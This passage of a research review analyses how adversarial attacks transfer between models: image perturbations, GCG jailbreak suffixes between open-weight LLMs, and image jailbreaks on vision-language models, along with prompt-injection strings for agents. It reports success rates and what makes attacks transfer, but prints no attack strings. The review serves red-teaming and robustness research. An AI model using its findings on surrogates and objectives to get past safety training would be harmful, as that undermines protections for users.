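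Liu and colleagues also measured gradient alignment between the networks and found average cosines of only 0.01 to 0.04. This is still above chance, since two random directions in an image of about 150,000 values would typically have a cosine of around 0.002. But by the first-order formula, a transferred attack should keep only 1% to 4% of the white-box gain. This prediction roughly held for very small alterations, averaging one or two brightness levels out of 255, and the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. The high transfer rates came with alterations of about 23 levels, where the formula is no longer a good approximation. For one photograph, Liu and colleagues drew the regions in which each network gave the correct label and found that their boundaries lay close together, even though the gradients were nearly perpendicular. A long enough step will therefore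 probably cross all the boundaries, as with the zigzag boundaries in the theory.

Gradient alignment therefore did not predict how much would transfer, but it may still have helped in choosing a surrogate. When ResNet-152 was the target, untargeted attacks succeeded on 81% of the images with ResNet-101 as the surrogate (cosine 0.04), 77% with ResNet-50 (0.03), 78% with VGG-16 (0.02) and 61% with GoogLeNet (0.01). When VGG-16 was the target, all four surrogates had a cosine of 0.02 and success rates between 79% and 81%. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on 100 images and cosines rounded to two decimal places, but it agrees with the gradient regularity, which is a claim about ranking.

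### Smoother surrogates, up to a point

The surrogate regularity held less well in deep networks. The main evidence comes from adversarial training, a defence in which developers add adversarial images to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Adversarial training makes the loss smoother, which suggests that more robust surrogates should produce attacks that transfer better.

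Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained surrogates against perturbations of increasing size on two ten-class photograph datasets. Transfer improved when the training perturbations were small, then declined as they grew. Over the same range, the surrogates' smoothness increased rapidly and then levelled off, while the alignment of their gradients with the targets' fell steadily. This suggests that slight robustness helps because the surrogate gains a lot of smoothness for a small loss of alignment, whereas further robustness reduces alignment and adds little smoothness.

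Zhang and colleagues attribute the falling alignment to the training data. Adversarial images differ subtly from natural photographs, so a model trained on many of them learns from different data than the target did. The researchers tested this explanation with other methods that change the training images, including Cutmix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another. All of them reduced gradient alignment. With an ordinary surrogate, 79.9% of untargeted attacks succeeded on one target, a ResNet-50. With Cutmix the rate fell to 46.4%, and with a stronger Cutmix setting it fell to 19.5%. The methods that gave surrogates the best accuracy on ordinary images gave the worst transfer, so an attacker cannot choose a surrogate by accuracy alone.

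The best degree of smoothness also depends on how much the attack may change each pixel. One of their surrogates was trained with a penalty on large input gradients, which is close to the regularisation that the classical work recommends. When each pixel could change by at most 4 levels out of 255, this surrogate did worse than an ordinary one against the target DenseNet-121, at 63.7% compared with 70.7%. When the limit was 16 levels, it did slightly better, at 99.9% compared with 98.6%. This fits the mathematics, in which curvature matters more over a longer step. A third surrogate was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose close neighbours also give a low loss. It reached 88.5% at the smaller limit, and although it was less smooth than the surrogate with the penalty, it preserved gradient alignment better.

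Zhang and colleagues describe their results as partly in conflict with those of Demontis and colleagues, but the two conflict only on the claim that more regularisation is always better. The classical experiments compared only two levels of complexity for each algorithm, so they could not have detected a peak between or beyond them. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, again found that perturbations from adversarially trained image models transfer better than those from standard models. They conclude that a developer who releases a robust model may be giving attackers a better surrogate.

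### Commercial image services

Most of these laboratory tests gave the attacker more help than a company would. The five networks that Liu and colleagues compared were all trained on ImageNet, so surrogate and target shared their training data. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticises the usual evaluations of transferable attacks for relying on an assumption that breaks the black-box condition, and proposes tests that give the attacker no prior knowledge of the target. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and concluded that the field has had no standard framework for comparing such attacks, which may have biased earlier assessments. Rankings of surrogates and attack methods from different papers therefore need some caution, even when each paper is sound.

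Liu and colleagues tested their images on Clarifai, a commercial service, without knowing its model or training data. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the targeted images optimised on VGG-16 alone, and labels close to the chosen one for 2%. For images optimised on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. Producing a chosen label was therefore harder than producing any wrong label in a closed system too, and using several surrogates raised both rates without closing the gap. The researchers judged by eye whether labels were close to the chosen one, because Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's.

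In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on image services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined surrogates, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings and applied each to 200 photographs, producing 36,000 altered images to test object recognition. They did the same for classifying faces as male or female, except on Google's service, which did not offer this.

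Mao and colleagues measured complexity by the number of layers, which an attacker can choose by downloading a different version of a network. In object recognition, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers worked equally well as surrogates. In the face task, the 18-layer version was the best, about two percentage points ahead of the 50-layer one, as the surrogate regularity would suggest. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 points over the 11-layer one, while the 13-layer and 19-layer versions brought no improvement. They conclude that a surrogate of suitable depth beats both simpler and deeper ones.

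That conclusion is probably too strong. They tested only one downloaded network at each VGG depth, so the 16-layer version may have succeeded because of some peculiarity of that network rather than its depth. Depth is also different from regularisation, and a deeper network need not have a rougher loss. Still, the result counts against choosing a surrogate by its size. A surrogate can also be too simple. A two-layer network, which Mao and colleagues describe as the most complex surrogate in the classical experiments, reached only about 15% accuracy on their ten classes of objects, too little to be a useful stand-in for a commercial system.

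Other factors mattered far more than depth. In object recognition, the target service accounted for 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding the surrogate's pretraining and training data raised this to 65.6%, adding the attack algorithm raised it to 89.9%, and adding depth left it at 89.9%. Pretraining the surrogate on a large dataset made untargeted attacks slightly less successful and targeted ones slightly more so. Mao and colleagues infer from this that "similarity" between surrogate and target is not a single well-defined quantity, since greater similarity should have helped both kinds of attack.

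The attack algorithms that worked best made the largest overall changes to the image, measured by the Euclidean length of the perturbation. To test whether length alone could explain their success, Mao and colleagues generated random noise that moved every pixel up or down by 0.1, redrawing it until it fooled a surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. This method uses no gradient, yet on every service it did better than the gradient-based settings with ResNet surrogates did on average.

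| Service | Average misclassification rate over all ResNet settings | Misclassification rate with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

It is unclear whether the surrogate contributed much to the noise result. A change of 0.1, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 25 brightness levels. When Liu and colleagues added plain noise of roughly that strength to their photographs, their five networks misclassified 14% to 33% of the images. Some of the apparent transfer to commercial services may therefore come from ordinary damage to the image. The gradient regularity concerns only the effect of changing the image in the right direction, which an experiment can isolate only by comparing attacks with noise of equal magnitude.

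Experiments on classifiers had thus weakened the surrogate regularity more than the other two before researchers turned to language models. The target regularity had not failed in the same way, but it had become very hard to test. The four services had similar accuracy on ordinary photographs but very different error rates under attack, and outsiders do not know how complex any of them is. Their ranking also depended on the attacker's goal. Baidu's service was much easier to mislead than Alibaba's when any wrong label would do, but when the attack had to produce the surrogate's label, it succeeded on 2.9% of images at Baidu and 9.7% at Alibaba. Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the companies, because they had to decide by hand which of each service's labels counted as correct and how confident an answer had to be. They could check the link between large input gradients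 and vulnerability only on models they ran themselves, where it held.

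## Attack strings tested between open-weight language models

Researchers who test attack strings between open-weight language models mostly use models that developers have already released. They can easily observe which strings transfer, but because the models differ in size, training data and safety training all at once, it is hard to tell which property is responsible.

### Near-zero transfer to preference-trained models

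Meade and colleagues tested attack strings on 13 open-weight models. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient to optimise each string on 25 harmful requests at once, for up to 24 hours. Because one search can produce a far better string than another, they made three strings for every set of surrogates. They judged the responses with Llama-Guard, a model that recognises harmful content.

The first tests used three sets of surrogates that had worked well for Zou and colleagues: Vicuna 7B (7 billion parameters) alone, Vicuna 7B and 13B together, and both of these with Guanaco 7B and 13B. Six of the 13 targets were preference-trained: two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two of Google's Gemma and two versions of Starling. On all six, the average rise in success rate was close to zero for every surrogate set. Several models that were only fine-tuned were more vulnerable. Strings from two of the sets had some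 success on MPT-7B, and strings from the Vicuna sets also transferred to Guanaco 7B and Koala 7B. However, OpenChat 3.5 also resisted the strings, even though it had no preference training. Two other attacks, one that uses no gradients and one that evolves readable prompts, gave a similar pattern.

Meade and colleagues tried each of the six preference-trained surrogates alone and in three pairs, and none produced strings that transferred consistently. Strings optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, although the models share a developer and a tokeniser. Many of the strings barely worked even on the model used to optimise them. The three strings optimised on Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of 4 percentage points, or one extra harmful answer per string across 25 requests, and two of them produced no harmful answers at all. A string that fails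 on its own surrogate is unlikely to transfer, so this result is stronger evidence that Llama 2 is hard to attack than that it is a poor surrogate.

Meade and colleagues found near-zero rates and Zou and colleagues reported high ones in 2023, but the two studies agree where they overlap. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the original settings: a shorter search, the list of refusal phrases as judge, and the best of three strings counted for each model. Their rates for Guanaco 7B, MPT-7B and both sizes of Vicuna were similar to the original ones. Of these four models, only MPT-7B had not served as a surrogate, so only its rate measures transfer to a new model. They then added Llama 2 7B, which has no transfer result in the original paper, and found no transfer. The conclusions differ because Meade and colleagues tested more preference-trained models.

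Meade and colleagues measured how reliably a search finds strings that transfer, and they do not claim that none exist. *LARGO* (2025) reports a 31.37% success rate for strings carried from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 7B, the same pair of models. It uses a different method, in which the model decodes an optimised internal state into text, and it carried over only strings that had already succeeded on the surrogate. Meade and colleagues included strings that failed on the surrogate in their average. An attacker would also discard those strings, so the *LARGO* figure is closer to what a selective attacker could achieve, while theirs is closer to the yield of a typical search.

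### What a string changes inside the target

These differences may arise because some strings suppress refusal more strongly than others. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. The paper examined only one attack string on one small model, because strings that worked across both requests and models were difficult to find.

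Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) did the same kind of analysis on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They defined three measures using the refusal direction r, the model's activations a at the end of a harmful request, and its activations a′ at the end of the same request with an attack string attached.

- Refusal connectivity is a·r, which measures how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction.
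- Suffix push is a·r − a′·r, the amount by which the string reduces that activation.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to r, so it captures every other change the string makes.

Suppose there are only two dimensions and r is (1, 0). If the request alone gives (5, 2) and the request with the string gives (1, 5), the refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 4 and the orthogonal shift is 3.

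Ball and colleagues used four models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. On each model they optimised 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests, each from a different random seed. They then tried each string on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with a human checker on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000. Most of this data concerns transfer between requests on a single model. They analysed transfer between models for one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 9,900 combinations in each direction.

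They fitted a logistic regression that uses all three measures to predict whether a combination succeeds, allowing for some requests being easier and some strings stronger than others. Each coefficient gives the change in the log odds of success when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their average.

| Strings optimised on | Strings tested on | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
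|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (not significant) | −0.99 (not significant) | 1.59 (not significant) |

On Qwen 2.5, a rise of one standard deviation in suffix push multiplied the odds of success by about 21. Suffix push had the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where success depended more on how strongly the plain request activated refusal. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, and its sign varied. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a weak predictor of whether a string would carry over from one to the other.

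For strings from Llama 3.2 tested on Qwen 2.5, the pattern was much the same as within Qwen 2.5. For strings from Qwen 2.5 tested on Llama 3.2, none of the three measures had a significant effect, and together they accounted for only 4% of the variation. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes. Their explanation is plausible, because a regression cannot show what distinguishes successful strings when there are hardly any. For the same reason, the analysis cannot help forecast attacks on a target that resists nearly all of them, which is where a forecast would be most useful.

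Even where the suffix push works well, it cannot yet be used to forecast an attack's success, because measuring it means running the model on the request and string together, at which point one could read the answer. Measuring it also requires activations, which outsiders cannot obtain from a closed model. The push does seem to be a cause of success, not just a by-product. When Ball and colleagues rewarded a larger push during optimisation on Llama 3.2, the success rate over 40,000 combinations rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best setting. Rewarding it too heavily lowered the rate below 1.38%.

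### Why strings lose their effect on a second model

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, measured how much each input token affects a model's prediction about a request's intent by removing one token at a time. In their main illustration, they optimised an attack string on Llama 2 7B and tried it on Llama 2 13B. On the 7B model, the string accounted for 63% of the total effect, while the two words that made the request harmful accounted for 7% to 8% each. On the 13B model, the string's share fell to 35%, the two words' shares rose to 14% and 12%, and the model refused.

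Token order also mattered. When Lin and colleagues swapped the two halves of the string, its share on the surrogate itself fell from 63% to 40%, and the surrogate refused. They conclude that the search overfits by finding long combinations of tokens that work only in one order and with one model's parameters. This resembles the classical argument that attacks on complex surrogates exploit quirks of a single training run. But the result is not evidence for the surrogate regularity, because they did not compare surrogates of different complexity.

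The two accounts are compatible. If a target model gives a string less weight than the surrogate did, it should push the target's activations less far from refusal. Neither study measured both quantities on the same strings, so this link remains a conjecture.

The target model's tokeniser can also split a string into different tokens from the ones that were optimised. Nurlanov and colleagues compared six models and found that, on average, 49% of one model's vocabulary also appeared in another's. When another model's tokeniser split the text again, about 81% of the tokens survived in strings optimised on one model, and 84% in strings optimised on several. Losing almost a fifth of the tokens could well spoil an attack that depends on exact combinations of them. But this cannot explain the failed transfers between Llama 2 7B and 13B, which use the same tokeniser.

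### Comparing surrogates on the same target

Ball and colleagues found that strings from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than strings from Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 was the smaller model, with one billion parameters against three, so the result fits the surrogate regularity, but reversing the direction changes the target as well as the surrogate. Of the four models, Qwen 2.5 was the most susceptible to its own strings when they were applied to new requests, and Llama 3.2 was the least, so the asymmetry would appear even if both surrogates were equally good. The same problem affects *CCJA* (2025), which reports that readable prompts optimised on Llama 2 and Llama 3 stayed effective on Mistral and Vicuna, while prompts optimised on weaker models typically lost about 20% on stronger ones.

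Comparing surrogates requires testing strings from several of them on the same target. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) does this with five models of about seven billion parameters, in every pairing of surrogate and target, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The paper mainly examines whether a string works better before or after the request, and it reports how much the success rate rises when an attacker may try both positions. Subtracting that rise from the rate for both positions gives the rate for strings in their original position, after the request.

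| Surrogate | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna 7B | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

Each column holds the target fixed. Excluding strings optimised on the target itself, Llama 2 was the best surrogate for DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, and one point behind the best for Vicuna. Most of the leads are small. With 100 requests, a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the lead on Mistral may be partly due to chance. Eddoubi and colleagues do not report rates for the requests without a string, but this matters less for comparisons within a column because the baseline is the same for every surrogate.

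Llama 2 was also the hardest target, as no string from another model worked on it. The classical regularities predict this combination if low complexity makes a model both a better surrogate and a more resistant target. The results are therefore compatible with the surrogate regularity if Llama 2 is the least complex of the five models, but nobody has measured that. The models are about the same size, so size does not show which is simplest, and inferring that Llama 2 is simple from these results would be circular.

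Another possible explanation is how firmly the surrogate refuses, rather than its complexity. Llama 2 refuses firmly, so a search on it has to find a string with a strong effect on refusal, and that effect may be more than enough for a model that refuses less firmly. A search on Vicuna can stop at a weaker string. Deciding between the two explanations would require measuring how smooth each model's loss is, or comparing surrogates that refuse equally firmly but differ in complexity.

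These results also seem to conflict with those of Meade and colleagues, whose strings from Llama 2 did not transfer consistently to any model. The strings themselves probably explain the difference. Eddoubi and colleagues' strings worked on Llama 2 itself for 40% of requests. Meade and colleagues set a harder task, requiring each string to work on 25 varied requests at once, and many of their searches on preference-trained models failed. A strongly safety-trained model may therefore be a good surrogate only when the search on it succeeds.

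The search objective can matter as much as the surrogate. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) kept Llama 3 8B as the surrogate and removed two requirements that it describes as superfluous, including one that the answer follow a fixed pattern. The overall transfer rate across its targets rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. That gain is larger than any difference between surrogates for the same target in the table above. A surrogate that does poorly under one objective might do well under another, so a ranking of surrogates holds only for the attack that produced it.

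One other result in the table departs from the first-order formula. Strings optimised on DeepSeek worked on it for 11% of requests, compared with 19% for strings from Qwen and 20% for strings from Llama 2. As in the poisoning experiments of Demontis and colleagues, the search on DeepSeek may have got stuck in a poor local optimum.

### Size and safety training as measures of complexity

Testing the target regularity requires the opposite comparison, with the same strings tried on several targets. Lin and colleagues report such a comparison for strings optimised on Llama 2 7B. Measured by the list of refusal phrases, these strings succeeded on 1.4% of requests to Llama 2 13B and 1.7% to Llama 3.1 8B, but on 92.3% to Vicuna 13B and 96.1% to a Mistral model. The phrase list inflates the two high figures, but the gap between targets is still far larger than any gap between surrogates that Eddoubi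 and colleagues found. The target clearly matters a great deal, but it is less clear whether complexity is the reason, or what complexity would mean for a language model.

In the classical experiments, it mostly meant the strength of regularisation. Developers do not usually release versions of a language model that differ only in regularisation strength. Preference training often includes a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model, which is a kind of regularisation. But this penalty limits how much the model's answers change during training, not how steeply its loss responds to changes in the input, and none of the experiments described here varied the penalty's strength. The remaining differences to compare are size and the kind of safety training.

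Meade and colleagues provide the best evidence on safety training. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 7B without safety training in three ways: on answers written by the preference-trained Llama 2 7B, on a dataset with added examples of refusals, and on examples that a model had generated from written guidelines. On plain harmful requests, all three were almost as safe as preference-trained models. But after 100 steps of a direct attack, the success rate had risen by at least 40 points on each of them, including the one trained on the preference-trained model's answers, while it had not risen at all on the preference-trained Llama 2 7B. Strings from other models also transferred well to the version trained on examples of refusals, and hardly at all to the preference-trained Llama 2 7B. Size and starting point can't explain these differences, because all these versions of Llama 2 share them.

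Preference training may not be what protects a model. In the cleanest comparison of the two methods, Meade and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on one dataset, once by fine-tuning only and once by preference training, and found both versions about equally vulnerable. They suspect that the model was too small or the data too limited for preference training to work properly. Qwen 2.5 3B is another exception. It was the most susceptible of the four models that Ball and colleagues tested, despite its preference training. Several of the robust models had also been tested extensively by people trying to make them misbehave, so the label "preference-trained" may partly reflect a developer's overall effort on safety.

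Most of the evidence on size goes against the target regularity, which would predict that larger models are more vulnerable if size were the right measure of complexity. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) attacked four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 directly, with a faster variant of Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The success rate was 100% on the model with 270 million parameters, though its answers had become incoherent. It was 57.7% with one billion parameters, 33.6% with four billion and zero with 12 billion. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that direct attacks succeed less often on larger models.

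The Gemma figures have several limitations. Cakar and colleagues used the list of refusal phrases to judge answers. In a separate experiment on Llama 2 7B, 39% of answers counted as harmful under that list even without an attack string, compared with none under two judge models. Small models that ramble could score highly for the same reason. The researchers also limited the search to the same amount of computation for every model, so a longer search might have succeeded against the larger ones. Their experiment does not separate the effect of model size from that of better safety training.

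Direct attacks are a poor test of the target regularity because one model serves as both surrogate and target. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* suggests that larger models have a more complex loss surface, which makes good strings harder to find. If so, that complexity protects a model only when the attacker runs the search on that model. The classical argument is about how the target responds to an attack that has already been found.

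Li and Liu (2025) avoid this problem in *Logit-Gap Steering*. They optimised strings on the smallest model in a family and tested them on larger models in the same family. Their judge required an answer to comply and to stay on the topic of the request. The three columns below give success rates for a few words that begin an agreeable reply, used alone, after random characters, and, in the last column, after a string from Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

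| Target | Opening words alone | Random characters and opening words | Optimised string and opening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 68.9% | 70.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5% | 11.7% | 24.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.2% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.7% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.3% | 53.9% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5% | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.2% | 51.4% |

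Attack success fell steeply with model size in Qwen 2.5. In the Llama models, it fell up to eight billion parameters and then rose at 70 billion. There was less of a trend with size for Li and Liu's own method, which searches for more natural phrases and is scored as successful on a request if any of eight strings works. It succeeded on 91.4% of requests on the smallest Llama model and 83.3% on the largest. With strings from the older Qwen 2.5, it succeeded on 91.5% to 95.0% of requests on three Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

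Model size also mattered little in prompt injection, a related attack in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while carrying out a task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised strings for this purpose on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. On the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, strings optimised for a single task succeeded 24.4% of the time, and those optimised for many tasks succeeded 29.6% of the time. Success rates declined only gradually with size within the Qwen family, while most models from other developers resisted almost completely.

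Larger models are therefore not generally easier targets than smaller models in the same family, and are often harder ones. If complexity means size, this counts against the target regularity. Size may be the wrong measure, because larger models may also have had better safety training, or may have smaller input gradients despite having more parameters. In that case, the regularity has no measure of complexity that an outsider could look up before an attack.

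### The missing measurements of gradient alignment

The gradient regularity held up best in classifiers, but researchers have tested it least in language models. No published study appears to have measured gradient alignment between two language models and compared it with the transfer of attack strings. Among the closest work, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports cosines between gradients, for instance 0.158 between harmless training examples and answers to harmful requests. But these describe how training would change the weights of a single model, not how two models respond to changes in their input. Ball and colleagues measured activations instead, as did *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), which found that models with similar internal representations shared more vulnerabilities within a family but fewer across families.

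The cosine between two models' gradients could be measured for some pairs, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B, which share a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. For every position in an attack string, Greedy Coordinate Gradient computes a gradient with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. A string of 20 tokens therefore gives about 640,000 entries for each model, and the two lists can be compared because their entries refer to the same substitutions in the same order. A cosine near zero would fit the failure of strings to transfer between these models, while a high cosine would count against the gradient regularity, at least for strings made in this way.

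Until someone makes that measurement, the comparison by Li and Liu gives indirect evidence. If the surrogate's gradient were a good guide to the target's loss, strings found with its help should transfer better than random characters. In a single attempt, the average success rate across their 13 target models was about 35% for optimised strings with the opening words, 33% for random characters with the same words, and 35% for the words alone. Optimisation helped more clearly when the attacker had eight tries, with an average of 64.7%, compared with 54.4% for eight sets of random characters. The surrogate's gradient thus seems to aid transfer, but much less than in attacks on images, and too little to show in a single attempt.

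## Attack images tested between open-weight vision-language models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested on a large scale whether image jailbreaks transfer and found almost no transfer. Transfer was reasonable to expect in 2024 because attack images transferred between classifiers, attack strings had worked on some closed language models, and an attacker can use gradients to adjust an image's pixels directly instead of searching through tokens.

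### More than 40 models and almost no transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open-weight models, including 18 they built themselves. They mainly used Prismatic, a suite of models that combine a few standard parts in different ways. Each model has a vision encoder, a language model and a small connector network that converts the encoder's features into vectors the language model can process alongside the text. Many of the models share an encoder or a language model, so the researchers could test whether sharing either one helps an attack transfer.

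The researchers optimised each image to make harmful answers more probable across a set of harmful requests, then tested it on new requests. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, scored how harmful the answers were and how much they would help the person asking. The researchers also tried two specialised classifiers, but dropped them because the classifiers' verdicts often differed from the researchers' own. They compared each optimised image with the same image before optimisation, to account for requests that a model would have answered anyway.

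In the first experiments, each image was optimised against one of 30 models. Every image worked on that model, usually within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model. Changing the starting image or the set of requests did not improve transfer.

Using several surrogates did not improve transfer either, although it had done so for targeted attacks between classifiers. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images against three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group and on none outside it. Optimising an image against eight models took about as many steps as optimising it against one.

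These results contradict an earlier report by Niu and colleagues, who described image jailbreaks that transferred between open-weight models. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from how Niu and colleagues measured success. Niu and colleagues counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, and did not report how often the models complied without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same model one of the published example requests without an image, they got almost the same harmful answer.

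### Partial transfer between near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer where it should be easiest, between four models with the same encoder, the same language model and the same random starting weights in the connector. One was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus additional data. An image optimised on the first model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model.

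They also tested copies of one model saved at different points in its training. An image optimised on the copy saved after one pass through the training data worked best on copies saved after 1.25 and 1.5 passes, and less well after two. After three passes the score was about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. Further training on the same data therefore removed most of the effect.

Changing the order of training eliminated transfer. Developers can train the connector and the language model together from the start (one stage), or train the connector alone first and then both together (two stages). Images optimised on a one-stage model had no effect on a two-stage model built from identical parts. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to starting the joint training with a different connector. They infer that how a model feeds visual features into its language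 model is critical for transfer.

Their last experiment used nine models that each differed from a common design in at most one detail of training. For each target, they optimised images on one, two or all eight of the other models as surrogates. Transfer improved with each increase in the number of surrogates, and with eight the score came close to its maximum. The model trained in two stages was again the exception, with no transfer even from eight surrogates.

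Attack images made with eight surrogates worked when the surrogates were near copies of the target, but not when they were merely varied. Someone attacking a closed model would rarely have even one near copy, except perhaps when a company's service runs on a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model.

### Images and text in one token stream

All the models in these experiments join a separate vision encoder to a language model. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) instead studied Chameleon, a family of models from Meta. Chameleon converts an image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a single network processes them in the same sequence as the text. The conversion has abrupt jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Rando and colleagues therefore trained a small network to approximate it smoothly and optimised their images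 using gradients passed through that network.

On Chameleon 7B, the best images produced harmful answers to 72.5% of 80 requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. The same images produced none on Chameleon 30B. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a separate vision encoder, they raised the rate from 8.8% to 10%, a difference of one request. Attack strings optimised on Chameleon 7B did better on LLaVA-1.6, though not reliably. The best reached 41.3% and the worst 7.5%, below the rate without an attack.

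The failures to transfer are weaker evidence than they first appear. Chameleon 30B refused 98.8% of the requests without an attack, and the attack strings succeeded on at most 6.3%, so it may be a hard target for any method. Images optimised through one version of the shortcut failed completely even on Chameleon 7B when the researchers restored the normal conversion to tokens, so they had little chance of working on LLaVA-1.6, which has no such shortcut. The failure of images made with the other version is more informative, because those images still succeeded on 47.5% of requests under normal conversion, at least when each image served a single request.

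### An image as a change inside the language model

Gupta and colleagues explain these failures with the distinction behind their theorem, between attacks on a model's input and attacks on its internal representation. They class image jailbreaks as internal attacks because of how the connector works. Each text token has a fixed embedding, so typed text can give the language model only a limited set of vectors. The connector computes further vectors from the image, and these can take values that no text would produce. An altered image therefore affects the language model much like a direct change to its internal activations. The effect of changing a given pixel depends on the connector, and each connector has learnt its own mapping. This would explain why initialising the connector differently blocked transfer even when every part was the same.

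They first tested the distinction on ten ResNet18 image classifiers, which they trained from different random starting points to about 95% accuracy. They then optimised perturbations on some of these networks, the surrogates, to make them assign images of one class to another chosen class. Perturbations of the pixels worked nearly as well on other networks as on the surrogates. Perturbations of activations inside the networks worked on the surrogates but much less well on others. These occasionally transferred at the first layer, where the networks' representations had probably diverged least. Adding surrogates made no clear difference. The experiment shows that where an attack is applied can determine whether it transfers. However, the smallest limit on pixel changes was 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, so the experiment is weak evidence about faint perturbations.

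For language models, Gupta and colleagues tested soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker optimises directly and places before the request in place of tokens. They optimised soft prompts on eight models and tried each one on the other models with vectors of the same length. The soft prompts often worked on the model they were optimised on, but hardly ever on another. Success on the original model also varied widely between runs. The paper compares these results with the success of Zou and colleagues' attack strings on closed models. Zou and colleagues attacked different models, however, and such strings rarely transfer to preference-trained models, so the two kinds of attack may differ less in transfer than the comparison suggests.

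Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters on three datasets and saved copies during training, giving them 13 models including the original. Soft prompts optimised on one model consistently worked on others, often as well as on the model they were optimised on. This matches the partial transfer of images between near-identical vision-language models.

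Gupta and colleagues also tested 16 models from the Prismatic suite, in which images had failed to transfer. They optimised attack strings on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14, without any image. Success ranged from 0% to 100% across the targets of a single attack. It tended to be higher when surrogate and target had the same language model, while a shared vision encoder made little difference. Without an image, a Prismatic model is its language model after some extra training, so many of these pairs were closely related and some transfer was expected. But the images of Schaeffer and colleagues had failed even between models with the same language model, so text did transfer better than images in this suite.

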